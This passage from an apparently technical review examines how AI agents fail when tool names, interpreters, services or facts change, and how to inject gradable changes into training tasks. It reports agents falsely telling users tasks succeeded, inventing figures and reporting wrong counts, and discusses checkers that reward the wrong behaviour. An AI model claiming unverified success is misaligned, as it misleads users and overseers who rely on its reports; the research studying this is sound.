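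Fu and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in agents fine-tuned on trajectories. After choosing a wrong action in an unfamiliar environment, these agents tended to repeat it for some time, regardless of the environment's feedback. Fu and colleagues attribute this to memorised trajectories, and address it by training on recordings that contain mistakes and corrections.

Gu and colleagues counted how often agents used action names that no longer worked. In SciWorld with actions renamed to synonyms, Gemma3-4B did so 0.15 times per task before fine-tuning and 13.2 times after. Qwen3-8B's count rose from 0.01 to 3.7. In several environments with few actions, the count stayed at or near zero.

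Database queries are an exception. The name that PIPE changes in these tasks is the label sql, which opens a block of code and becomes query or z. Under synonym renaming, Gemma3-4B used the old label almost seven times per task before fine-tuning and less than once afterwards. It had presumably seen many SQL blocks labelled sql in pretraining. Pretraining can therefore make a model tend to keep using particular names, as well as help it use new ones.

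Using old action names explains only part of the drop in score. In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B used old names less often when actions were renamed with symbols (2.1 times per task) than with synonyms (5.5), yet it scored lower with symbols (4.5 versus 10.5). It probably also confused the symbols with one another, since it had to keep track of 13.

### Interface Reliance

A fall in score could have many causes, so Gu and colleagues also measured preference directly. They gave agents both sets of names at once, the original and the synonyms, and told them that both worked. They ran every test twice, swapping which set came first in the prompt. *Interface Reliance*, or IR, is

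IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log( (n_old(k) + α) / (n_new(k) + α) ) ]

where K is the number of tasks, and n_old(k) and n_new(k) are the number of times the agent used the original names and the synonyms in task k. The constant α, which they set to 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent used the original names about three times as often.

The logarithm keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result, which matters because an agent usually sticks with whichever name it used first. For example, if an agent uses the old name 20 times in one task and the new name once in another, the two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, nearly all of it due to the long task, while the formula gives about 3.2.

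In SciWorld, the four open models had IRs between 0.22 and 0.88 before fine-tuning, so if anything they favored the synonyms. After fine-tuning, their IRs were between 2.65 and 7.69. The highest IRs, 15.5 and 9.9, came from two AgentLM models in AgentBench's ALFWorld. The renamed words there were THOUGHT and ACTION, the labels that introduce the parts of the agent's output, rather than household actions.

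The IR results don't always match the scores. In AgentBench's WebShop, where renaming the actions cut AgentLM's score to almost zero, the same two AgentLM models had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93. An agent that always used whichever set of names came first in the prompt would also get an IR of 1, because the two runs would cancel out. The old names may also have helped the agent simply by being in the prompt, so an IR near 1 doesn't show that an agent can manage without the names it learned.

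GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72 in the operating-system tasks, higher than one of the AgentLM models. The options in those tasks included "bash", the usual name for a Linux command line, and "exec", a made-up alternative. This looks like another preference learned in pretraining.

### How the dependence develops during training

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of AgentBench trajectories and tested it after each pass. In the database tasks, early training raised the score with the original names, lowered the scores with new names and raised IR. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker in the operating-system tasks. In a similar experiment with SciWorld trajectories, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, the gap between scores with original and new names persisted through all eight passes.

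A developer who watches only the score with the original action names would miss this, and might stop training when the agent is especially brittle. Testing each saved version with renamed actions as well would reveal the problem with modest extra work.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions mean when there are few actions and plenty of recordings, and fall back on memorised names when there are many actions. SciWorld (26 renamed actions), ALFWorld (13), TextCraft (3) and SQLGym (1) fit this explanation. But WebShop has only 2 and produced the worst collapse in the study, so the number of actions can't fully explain the results. Gu and colleagues also propose splitting complicated recordings into simpler ones that each focus on one tool, but they did not test this.

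Agents trained with reinforcement learning show the same dependence. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO to call functions. Interface changes absent from training cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, of which they recovered 10.5% by penalising the agent for making different choices when given equivalent interfaces. Their explanation, which resembles the argument about rereading, is that if the interface never changes in training, an agent earns the same reward for recognising a familiar name as for reading the description.

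### Interpreters that keep or clear the agent's variables

An interface also has rules that are less visible than its names. Some agents act by writing short Python programs. The interpreter that runs them may be *persistent*, keeping the agent's variables between turns, or *resetting*, clearing them after every turn. A controlled experiment tested whether agents learn to depend on the kind of interpreter they were trained with.

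The main task is a packing problem in which the agent has to choose a valuable selection from 40 to 65 items under a weight limit. Each item's weight, value and class are hidden until the agent inspects it. Only four classes are allowed, and the agent has to discover which. The score is the value of its selection as a share of the best possible value.

The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash solve the same tasks with both kinds of interpreter, and kept 1,000 tasks for which both recordings were good enough. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the persistent recordings and another on the resetting ones. Then they tested each copy with both interpreters on 25 new tasks, once with a limit of 80 tool calls per turn and once with a limit of 25.

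| Interpreter in training | Interpreter in the test | Score, 80 calls per turn | Score, 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Resetting | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Resetting | Resetting | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Resetting | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The copy trained with the persistent interpreter failed in two ways when its variables disappeared. With 80 calls per turn, it mostly wasted effort. It could inspect every item within one turn, and it rebuilt its notes when the reset erased them. It still reached 0.61, but used 4.4 times as many tokens as it did with the persistent interpreter.

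With a limit of 25 calls per turn, the same habit badly hurt the agent, which ran out of turns in 23 of the 25 tasks. It began one long loop to inspect all the items, and the limit stopped it partway. The reset then erased the partial list, and the agent started again from the first item. It made 681 inspections per episode on average but saw only about 26 different items. With a persistent interpreter, it needed 89 inspections to see about 37.

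The items the agent had already inspected included a selection worth 71% of the best possible value, but it spent its turns looking at them again and achieved only about a tenth of that. Lack of information was therefore not the main obstacle.

The copy trained with the resetting interpreter also did worse when switched to the persistent one, scoring 0.23 instead of 0.51 with 80 calls per turn. This is more surprising because the persistent interpreter offers the agent more, but apparently an unfamiliar setup can still hurt performance.

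As in PIPE, the difference was present from the first turn and was not hidden. The prompt stated whether variables would persist between turns and gave examples of how to work in that setting. After each turn, the agent also saw a list of the variables still available. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can set aside a habit from training when the prompt tells it to. It does not test whether the agent would notice if the interpreter began to reset halfway through.

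The two copies are not perfectly comparable, because recordings made with the resetting interpreter were about 2.3 times as long as those made with the persistent one. It is safer to compare one copy's scores with each interpreter. For the copy trained with the persistent interpreter, lowering the limit from 80 calls to 25 widened the gap between those scores by 0.44. The gap widened by similar amounts in a second run and when the experimenters repeated the training on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

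Results were more moderate on two other tasks, finding a way through a hidden network and working out a hidden rule. On both, the copy trained with the persistent interpreter scored lower when given a resetting one, but the tighter limit did not clearly widen the difference. Agents worked on these tasks in short bursts of calls, so the limit seldom interrupted them.

The experimenters also tried to fix the problem without retraining, by preserving the agent's variables for the next turn when the limit cut a turn short. This removed the missing-variable errors on those turns but closed only 17% of the gap in score, because the agent kept starting over. When they also told the agent which variables had been preserved, it started over after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score did not improve. This information conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which still described an interpreter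 that reset and showed examples of rebuilding lost work. An agent trained to resume interrupted work might have made better use of the preserved variables.

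## Agents that used a tool before it silently changed

The agents in the renaming and interpreter tests had learned their habits in training, and their prompts described the new interface from the start. An agent can also form a habit while it works, because a call succeeded earlier. In *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues let agents use a service successfully, changed it without notice, and then gave them a second task of the same kind.

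### Two versions of one service

The experiment uses a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in a single detail. Some changes rename a field or its values, so "attendees" becomes "guests", or the priorities "urgent" to "low" become p0 to p3. Others keep a number's range but change its meaning. Priority 1 goes from highest to lowest, day 0 from Monday to Sunday, and a meeting's length from minutes to seconds. Real software also differs in such details. Python's weekday function returns 0 for Monday, while JavaScript's returns 0 for Sunday.

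All the changes are silent. The service ignores unrecognized fields, keeps the old value if the new one is invalid, and interprets numbers by its current rule, but it always replies that it accepted the call. The agent can check three sources: the tool definition in its input, which always matches the running version; a search tool that returns the current documentation; and read tools that return stored values in plain words such as "Highest" or "Tuesday".

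An episode consists of two tasks in one conversation. The agent does the first task itself, and the attempt counts only if the service stores what the user asked for. The final task runs in one of three arms. In the *valid experience* arm, the service is still the same version. In the *out-of-date experience* arm, it has switched to the other version. In the *no experience* arm, the agent gets only the final task. The final tasks are the same in all three arms, and every change is tested in both directions, so a difference between the arms can't be due to one version being harder. Six models, including Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran 12,624 episodes across all conditions. The analysis excludes 136 of these episodes, mostly because the agent never completed the first task in ten attempts.

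In one calendar episode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash schedules a first meeting with the participants listed under "attendees", and the service stores them. The service then switches versions, and the user asks for a 60-minute "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The tool definition now lists a field called "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the call but stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user the event is scheduled. Without the first task, the same model uses "guests" and completes the task correctly.

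### What experience did to success

With *complete documentation*, the agent can look up every field and what every value means. With *incomplete documentation*, it can learn that priority runs from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. In that case, the first request includes the rule, for instance that 4 is the highest, and the final request omits it.

| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
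|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changes its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and only the documentation lists it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and the tool definition lists it | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete; a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The 63% in the first row depends mostly on whether the tool followed common conventions. Agents without experience always succeeded when January was month 1, but succeeded in 40% of runs when it was month 0. They always succeeded when the service measured meetings in minutes, but succeeded in 17% of runs when it used seconds.

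The drop to 23% is the easiest result to excuse, though it looks like the worst. The user had explicitly told the agent that priority 4 was the highest, and nothing since had contradicted this, so a careful person might well have made the same first call. The results with complete documentation count more heavily against the agents, because they could have found the right answer with one search or in the tool definition they already had.

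With complete documentation, agents with out-of-date experience reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs. That is far above the rates in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which found that agents reported success in 45 to 48% of their failures in parts of a customer-service benchmark, and in 75.8% of failures among coding agents that stated an outcome in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Much of the difference is presumably because the service accepts a useless call as if it were correct.

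### Why the agents did not notice

Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first write in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where a number had changed its meaning. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs. Their rate was about as low when the experience was out of date as when it was valid, which is unsurprising because the agents had no indication of which was the case. They behaved as if the chance of a change, q in the inequality qL > c, were zero.

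Agents' failure to follow the tool definition is harder to explain this way, because the definition was already in their input and took almost no effort to check. Agents wrote the old form in 69% of runs where the definition listed the new one. One GLM agent noticed that the definition no longer included "duration_minutes" but kept it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

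This resembles the WebShop agent that kept calling "click", except that here the example came from the agent's own conversation. In 135 of 144 first tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent had never opened the old documentation. It still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs, so it wasn't copying from the documentation. We can't tell from this experiment whether models copy themselves because of pretraining or because of later training in static environments.

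Success depended mostly on whether the agent checked its result. Among runs where the definition listed the current fields or a number had changed its meaning, there were 97 in which the agent used the old form and then read back the stored state, and 94 of those succeeded. In another 184, the agent used the old form without reading back, and 183 of those failed. Qwen3.8-Flash wrote the old form in 88% of runs, more often than most of the other models, but it read back after every write and succeeded every time. MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5% of runs.

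### More experience, and experience kept in notes

Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The share of runs in which they searched before their first write fell from 4% to zero. Their earlier successes came before the change and are no evidence about the service after it, though an agent might reasonably trust a call more after ten successes than after one.

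Agents often use notes to carry experience from one session to the next. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave agents a final task that depended on information from an earlier one. For example, the first request might say that two people are "my review panel", and the final one asks for a meeting with the panel. Without the first task, agents succeeded in 3 to 10% of cases.

| Where the agent keeps its experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
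|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | 100% | 47% |
| A memory file it wrote | 99% | 72% |
| The three best-matching entries from that file | 96% | 76% |
| A reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% |

The agents nearly always remembered the right people but put them in the wrong field. Between 60 and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value. Notes still did less harm than the full conversation, though nobody tested why. One reason may be that agents with notes searched the documentation in 24 to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation. Notes also leave out the exact earlier call, which may give the agent less to copy.

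### What helps, and what it costs

The next table shows how often agents with out-of-date experience succeeded when the experimenters modified the final task or the service. Calls are the average number of times the software ran the model per task. Agents with valid experience and no remedy averaged 2.9 calls with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete documentation.

| Remedy | Complete documentation | Calls | Incomplete documentation | Calls |
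|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| The same instruction, in the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | not tested | |
| The documentation itself, in the tool description | 55% | 3.6 | not tested | |
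| The documentation itself, in the request | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Every write returns the stored object | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |

Agents mostly ignored the update notice, which gave the date of the update and linked to the documentation. Adding a version number to a memory file helped only slightly more.

The effect of the instruction to read the documentation depended on where it was placed. When it was in the system prompt, which sets general rules for the whole conversation, agents searched in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of final tasks. They succeeded less often than agents given no remedy, presumably because they had read the old documentation and assumed it was still current. When the same sentence was at the end of the request, every agent searched, but this didn't help if the documentation lacked the answer.

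Placement can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction to read back was in the system prompt, and agents with complete documentation followed it in 92% of final tasks. Agents may treat documentation as something they have already read, and a new calendar event as new work that needs checking. Training in unchanging worlds would produce the same difference, because it rewards only checking new work.

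A read-back also helps when the documentation doesn't mention the change. An agent that asked for the highest priority and finds "Lowest" in the stored task can try another number. This took 10.6 calls on average, including the repairs. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many calls the instruction adds when nothing has changed, which is the usual situation, but it would presumably be only one or two.

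They did measure that overhead for two other remedies. With valid experience, the instruction to read the documentation raised the average number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and increased the input text by 40%. A service that returned the stored object with every write added no calls. This looks like the best option for anyone who controls the service, though in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that showed the error and did not write again. With this remedy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 33% to 98%, but MiniMax-M3 rose only from 7% to 43%.

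Read-back can also mislead when a system takes time to show a change, because a read right after a write may return the old state. The small test services did not expose this weakness. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore describes checks that can return true, false or unknown, and warns that a check that is too strict may trigger a needless retry. Retrying a booking or a payment could do more damage than leaving the result unconfirmed.

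### Hand-written histories

Researchers who study agent memory often write the agent's history themselves, because this takes fewer resources than having each agent generate its own. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with two hand-written versions of the first task. Both contained the correct call and a confirmation, but only one included a read-back.

With the first version, agents succeeded in 88% of final tasks after the change, compared with 46% when they had done the first task themselves. They copied the check from the history along with the call, and 84% read back their result. A researcher who included a check in the history would have measured a loss of 11 points instead of 54, and might have concluded that silent changes have little effect.

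The version without a read-back gave 58%, even though only 17% of agents read back afterward, compared with 30% after their own first task. So something besides the missing check makes an agent's own history more harmful. The agent may imitate its own calls more closely than someone else's.

The result is mildly encouraging for trajectory fine-tuning. If agents copy a check they see once in a conversation, training them on recordings full of checks might teach the habit more permanently. But this experiment did not train any model, and the effect may not carry over from a conversation to training.

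### How far the result reaches

The tasks were short, the services were synthetic, and all six models ran in the same simple loop with no separate planning or verification stage. Each service changed in only one detail. Real updates often change several things at once, and some of those changes produce errors.

The change also happened between two requests in a conversation rather than during a task. A new request is a natural time to reread the tool definition, and an agent halfway through moving a booking site has no new request to prompt it. But a long task also gives the agent more chances to see evidence of its mistake, so the failure rate for changes during a task could be higher or lower than in this experiment.

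None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, but stronger agents can also fail when something changes during a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested 17 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on pairs consisting of an unchanged task and a version of it in which a tool or session changed partway through. No system completed both tasks in any pair, though strict checks may partly explain why every system scored zero.

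### Silent failures in real services

The small test services accept almost anything, but real ones might not. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately flawed queries to commercial data services from 27 vendors. For each filter, they compared a query without the filter, one with a correct value and one with a flawed value. If the flawed query returned the same results as the query without the filter, the service had ignored the filter.

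In a people-search service, for example, a search for vice presidents at companies with "51,200" employees (the vendor's format for 51 to 200) found 28,417 people. The same search with "51-200" produced no error but found 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no limit on company size. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" also produced no error, but it returned nobody.

Whether a flawed query produced an error depended on how the vendor had published the rule it broke. All 111 queries that broke a rule in the machine-readable schema, such as a list of allowed values, produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. Li and colleagues reached the vendors through a gateway called Monid, and its validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the result shows what a validator can enforce but is little evidence of how carefully vendors handle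 bad input.

The figure of 44 out of 61 is not an estimate for services in general, because the sample wasn't random and the queries only read data. The researchers are also affiliated with Monid. But the conditions for silent failure are widespread. In 2,501 public interface descriptions, about 85% of parameters had no rule that a program could check.

The same study shows how agents respond to an empty result caused by a term the service doesn't know. In 11 of 94 such runs across twelve models, the agent tried another value, but it never found the right one. In 41% of runs it told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. For the worst parameter, listing the allowed values in the schema cut failures from 88 in 88 attempts to none in 89. If a vendor kept such a list up to date, many silent changes would produce errors that an agent can see.

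A separate test supports the finding that silent failures are common. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found at least one silent failure in 11 of 15 public research databases. A wrong filter name could inflate a count up to 691 times.

They also looked for a remedy for queries, which store nothing that the agent could read back. Their software checks that the number of records matching a condition plus the number not matching it equals the total. Warning the agent about a mismatch barely helped, much like the update notice. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs without the check and in 70.1% with a warning. When the software withheld the suspect number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because agents mostly answered that they could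 not determine the count. Three GPT-5.6 models tested without protection were wrong in 59 to 89% of faulty runs, so this weakness is not confined to small models.

### When the agent can see that a call failed

In two other studies, agents learn a set of tools that then changes without notice, but they can see from the results that their old calls no longer work. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at a time. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, mostly by calling the working group alongside the broken ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%. The test's accuracy measure multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each switch, so GPT-5.5's calls to the broken groups lowered its score. A prompt to reuse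 whatever worked last and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86, but made little difference to the two weakest models.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder et al., 2026) gave 28 tools meaningless names and reassigned seven of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished all 20 of its five-task episodes, but it averaged 194 actions instead of 116 and called an outdated name about 2.3 times per task. When an old name runs a different tool, an agent can try that tool's previous name and repeat this until it finds the tool it wants. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent's records are current, but the agents mostly searched name after name instead. Written notes reduced outdated calls for one model and increased them for another. When the benchmark added random failures and time limits to the name changes, Claude Sonnet 5 finished none of the episodes.

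Both studies agree with *Experience Rot* that agents tend to start with the old call. They also suggest that strong models can often recover, though inefficiently, once the failure is visible.

### Changes that agents could find but don't look for

A model's training data also goes out of date. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether agents with web search look for changes since their training ended. They collected cases of people dying or leaving office between February and June 2026 and wrote two questions about each. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, the direct question is whether he is alive, and the indirect one is which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book. An agent that suggests Hoare for the foreword has missed the change.

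They kept an indirect question for a model only if that model recommended the person all three times with search switched off. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had probably found out about the change. This selection also makes the failure rates higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

At high reasoning effort, nearly all set-ups of the eight models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. But with each provider's own search tool, the median gap between direct and indirect questions was still 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. The gap varied widely. With a shared search tool and low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.5% on direct questions and 26.5% on indirect ones. GPT-5.4 at high effort had a gap of only 5.5 points.

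Most of the failures happened because the models did not check. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the model ran no search that could have revealed the death in at least three quarters of its failures on questions about deaths. Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort did not search at all for 68% of these questions, but it answered 79% correctly when it searched at least twice. More reasoning effort helped almost entirely by making models search.

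The gap was smaller for departures from office, with a median of 15 points at high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check offices more readily because officeholders change routinely. If so, the models presumably learned in pretraining roughly how quickly different kinds of facts go out of date. But they give too little weight to the consequences of relying on an outdated fact. Deaths are rarer than changes of office, but inviting a dead person to write a foreword is at least as useless as writing to a former mayor.

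Agents sometimes don't use what they have already found. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In over 90% of AppWorld attempts, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. A judge model examined the reasoning in attempts that ignored the solution and found that the agents did not mention it, which suggests they weren't rejecting it as cheating or a trap. This is consistent with the agents that wrote "attendees" even though they had been shown "guests".

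Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made this worse. A model trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of AppWorld attempts, compared with 6.3% for the same model trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of fine-tuning meant to make agents more attentive, one of which removed files during a run and later restored them to imitate a changing environment. None increased the use of the solutions. This suggests that simply adding changes to recorded runs may not help much, although the researchers measured whether agents used an unexpected solution, not whether they recovered when a file disappeared.

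## Injecting changes into tasks that a program can grade

*Drift injection* means deliberately building a change into a task. Developers can use it to train agents to cope with change, but the changed task must still be gradable. A change made at random may leave the agent's plan intact or make the task impossible, and the checker may still grade against the old answer. STT-Arena, which Hui and colleagues published in May 2026, shows the whole procedure and is both a benchmark and a source of training tasks.

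### The task and its trigger

Hui and colleagues write a task as

T = (E, Φ, u, q, CL)

E is the environment, with its possible states S and its tools. The user's request is q, and u is a profile of the user's preferences and constraints. A second language model plays the user from this profile. It answers the agent's questions but volunteers nothing. CL is a checklist of conditions for success. Φ contains the *triggers*, which ordinary tasks lack. Each trigger consists of a condition c and an effect e:

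c: S × X → {0, 1}

e: S → S

The condition c takes the current state and the context X (the time and place) and returns 1 when the change is due. The effect e changes the state, for example by editing a record or removing a tool. If the agent's action produces the state s′, the next state is e(s′) when c returns 1, and s′ otherwise.

The world can now change without any action by the agent, but only in ways the developer specified beforehand, so the developer can also write a checker for the changed world.

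### Building the tasks

The pipeline starts with an environment in which nothing changes by itself. Hui and colleagues took user requests from three public collections and used a language model to select those that involve stored records and whose outcome depends on time or place. For each request, Qwen-3.5-397B wrote a small Python program containing the data and the tools. A filter rejected code that was unsafe or behaved randomly. A model then tried the tools with valid, invalid and extreme inputs, and the researchers discarded any environment that crashed or returned nothing. These checks make it more likely that a later tool failure comes from the injected change than from an existing bug.

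Next, the model wrote a *blueprint* containing the user's goal, the sequence of calls that would succeed if nothing changed, the trigger's condition and effect, the state after the change, and the steps that would then complete the task. In one published blueprint, the agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. Once the vehicle is on the road, an emergency order moves the clinic's closing time from 17:00 to 12:00. The agent has to cancel the delivery and send the insulin with another vehicle on a direct route.

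The model then added the trigger to the environment's code. Its instructions require the trigger to depend on the state or the agent's input, not on how many calls the agent has made. The tools must keep returning valid results, so the change appears in ordinary data instead of an invented error. Some triggers fire once, while others keep firing until the agent takes the right steps to recover.

The instructions also place the trigger inside a query, such as the one that lists the clinic's opening hours. The formal definition allows a change at any step, but here the change happens only if the agent makes that query while the condition holds. This is harmless if every reasonable route to the goal includes the query, but it makes the task a poor way to teach agents to check for changes, because checking triggers the change.

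To grade the result, the model wrote a list of success conditions and a Python function for each. In the insulin task, these functions check, among other things, whether the clinic received the shipment before the deadline. The functions grade only solvable tasks. For impossible tasks, no final state counts as success, so a language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent recognised that the task was impossible and told the user.

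The last stage tests whether the change matters. One agent plans a sequence of calls assuming nothing will change, and a second checks what happens when that plan runs. The trigger must fire at the intended point and make the change the blueprint specifies, and the original plan must fail. A model then looked for contradictions among the parts of each task, and three people reviewed the remaining tasks, leaving 227.

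The insulin blueprint has mistakes that these tests should catch. The original plan reads the clinic's hours before the vehicle leaves, but only a reading after it leaves triggers the change, so the original plan would never trigger it. The deadlines are also inconsistent, since the user wants the insulin before 08:00, the changed delivery window ends at 10:00, and the clinic closes at noon. The blueprint is an illustration and may not be among the final 227, but it shows how easily a model can write a task with no clear right answer.

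### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to book Ana the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May. There are three flights, and the cheapest becomes the most expensive after the agent's first search.

```
state
    fares    = {A1: 120, B2: 140, C3: 155}      # euros
    searched = false
    fired    = false
    bookings = []

tools
    search():
        searched = true
        return fares
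    book(flight, name):
        add {flight, name, paid: fares[flight],
             lowest: the lowest fare now} to bookings
        return the flight and the fare paid
    cancel(booking):
        remove it from bookings                 # free of charge

trigger
    condition: searched and not fired and bookings is empty
    effect:    fares[A1] = 190
               fired = true

after every tool call
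    give the agent the result
    if the condition holds, apply the effect

checks on the final state
    f1: bookings contains exactly one entry
    f2: that entry is in Ana's name
    f3: the fare paid equals the lowest fare at that moment
```

The environment returns the search result before it raises the fare, so the agent sees A1 at 120 euros. The booking tool also stores the lowest fare at the time of booking, because the check functions read only the final state, which would not otherwise include the fares at that time.

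As in STT-Arena, the reward is the share of checks passed.

| Agent | Calls | Result | Reward | Reward if the checker still expects A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts | search, search, book B2 | B2 for 140 euros | 1 | 0.67 |
| Does not adapt | search, book A1 | A1 for 190 euros | 0.67 | 1 |

Training with an outdated checker would reward the agent that overpaid and discourage the one that looked again. A third agent could book A1, notice 190 euros on the confirmation, cancel, search again and book B2. With an updated checker, it would also earn 1, so the task rewards checking the result after booking as well as checking beforehand.

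STT-Arena's benchmark score is stricter than this reward because it counts a task as solved only if every check passes. The agent that overpaid would score 0. Partial rewards help in training because they distinguish between failed attempts, but they can mislead. An agent that discovers the new fare but runs out of steps before booking would get a reward of 0, less than the agent that never noticed the change.

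### Requirements for sound injection

STT-Arena's construction implies five of the table's requirements for a good injected change. The others follow from the earlier argument about the value of checking.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The developer can reproduce the change | STT-Arena |
| The change makes the original plan fail | STT-Arena |
| The agent can discover the change with its tools | STT-Arena |
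| The checker grades against the changed world | STT-Arena |
| The task stays solvable, or the developer marks it impossible | STT-Arena |
| The agent cannot predict when the change will come | Reasoning |
| Some episodes contain no change | Reasoning |
| Attempts that training compares with one another face the same change | Reasoning |

Showing that a task can be solved requires a stricter test than STT-Arena's. Its final stage confirms that the old plan fails, but does not require a run in which a new plan succeeds. A task with a hidden flaw would then look very hard, because every attempt would fail. Singh and colleagues keep an altered command-line task only if the old reference solution fails and an adapted one succeeds. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later pipeline partly from the same lab as STT-Arena, applies the same two tests to its checkers.

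Training needs a separate reward for impossible tasks, because an agent rewarded only for finishing has no incentive to stop. Lv and colleagues found that agents trained with GRPO in an unchanging sandbox were weak at recognising tasks they could not complete.

A checker for the changed world also has to distinguish changes in what the user wants from changes in circumstances. In Yang and colleagues' example, if the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the checker should require a meeting at 16:00. If the room becomes unavailable, the checker should still require a meeting at 15:30, because nobody gave the agent permission to change the time. Their software revises only the checks affected by events that actually happened, and it confirms that the new checker matches the original when all events are switched off.

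The change should also come after the agent has seen the old value. Otherwise, the agent might pass simply because it never saw that value. In *EnvOS*, a framework for testing agents in office software, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) allow a change only after the application has shown the agent the old value. They also record separately what the application displayed and what reached the model. They tested their grading by feeding it deliberately damaged records. It caught 25 of the 39 records in a set from an outside generator, while simple checks of the logs caught 4. In training, each of the 14 records it missed could have produced a wrong reward.

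The flight task above fails the requirement of unpredictable timing. Its fare always changes right after the first search and never again, so an agent could learn to search twice and then book. This would look like careful checking but wouldn't help if a fare changed later. A better version would give the fare a small chance of changing after each call until the agent books. The developer can make these random changes reproducible by fixing the random seed in advance, as Yang and colleagues do.

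When changes occur at random times, a fare may change between the agent's last search and its booking, so even a careful agent will sometimes buy the wrong ticket. Free cancellation lets it recover. For a purchase that the agent can't undo, a fairer checker would test whether the agent made a sensible choice based on information it had recently checked.

Random timing also produces some episodes without a change, because the trigger sometimes never fires. STT-Arena includes a task only if its trigger fires, so it has no such episodes. An agent trained only on tasks like these may learn to expect exactly one change and stop checking after finding it. Training should probably also include irrelevant changes, such as a new fare on another route, so that agents don't abandon a good plan whenever anything changes. Kadu and colleagues use both unchanged episodes and irrelevant changes as controls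 in their tests.

Under the formula for the best interval between checks, n = √(2c / (hw)), training with changes 100 times as common as in real work would teach the agent to check ten times too often. Developers may still want frequent changes early in training, when agents rarely recover from them, but they should later bring the rate closer to that of real work.

### Whether attempts in one group should share a change

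GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, so it matters whether all attempts in the group face the same change. Suppose eight attempts at the flight task earn 1 for the right flight and 0 otherwise, and the agent searches again before booking in only one of them. In the first case in the table, the fare changes in all eight attempts. In the second, it changes in four, including the one where the agent searches again.

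| Attempts with a change | Advantage, careful attempt | Advantage, careless attempts without a change | Advantage, careless attempts with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | +2.65 | none in the group | −0.38 |
| Four of eight | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

In the mixed group, four careless attempts get the same credit as the careful one because they were lucky. Training on many groups would average out the luck, but the reward for checking would still be much weaker than in a group where every attempt faces the same change, which makes the comparison clearer.

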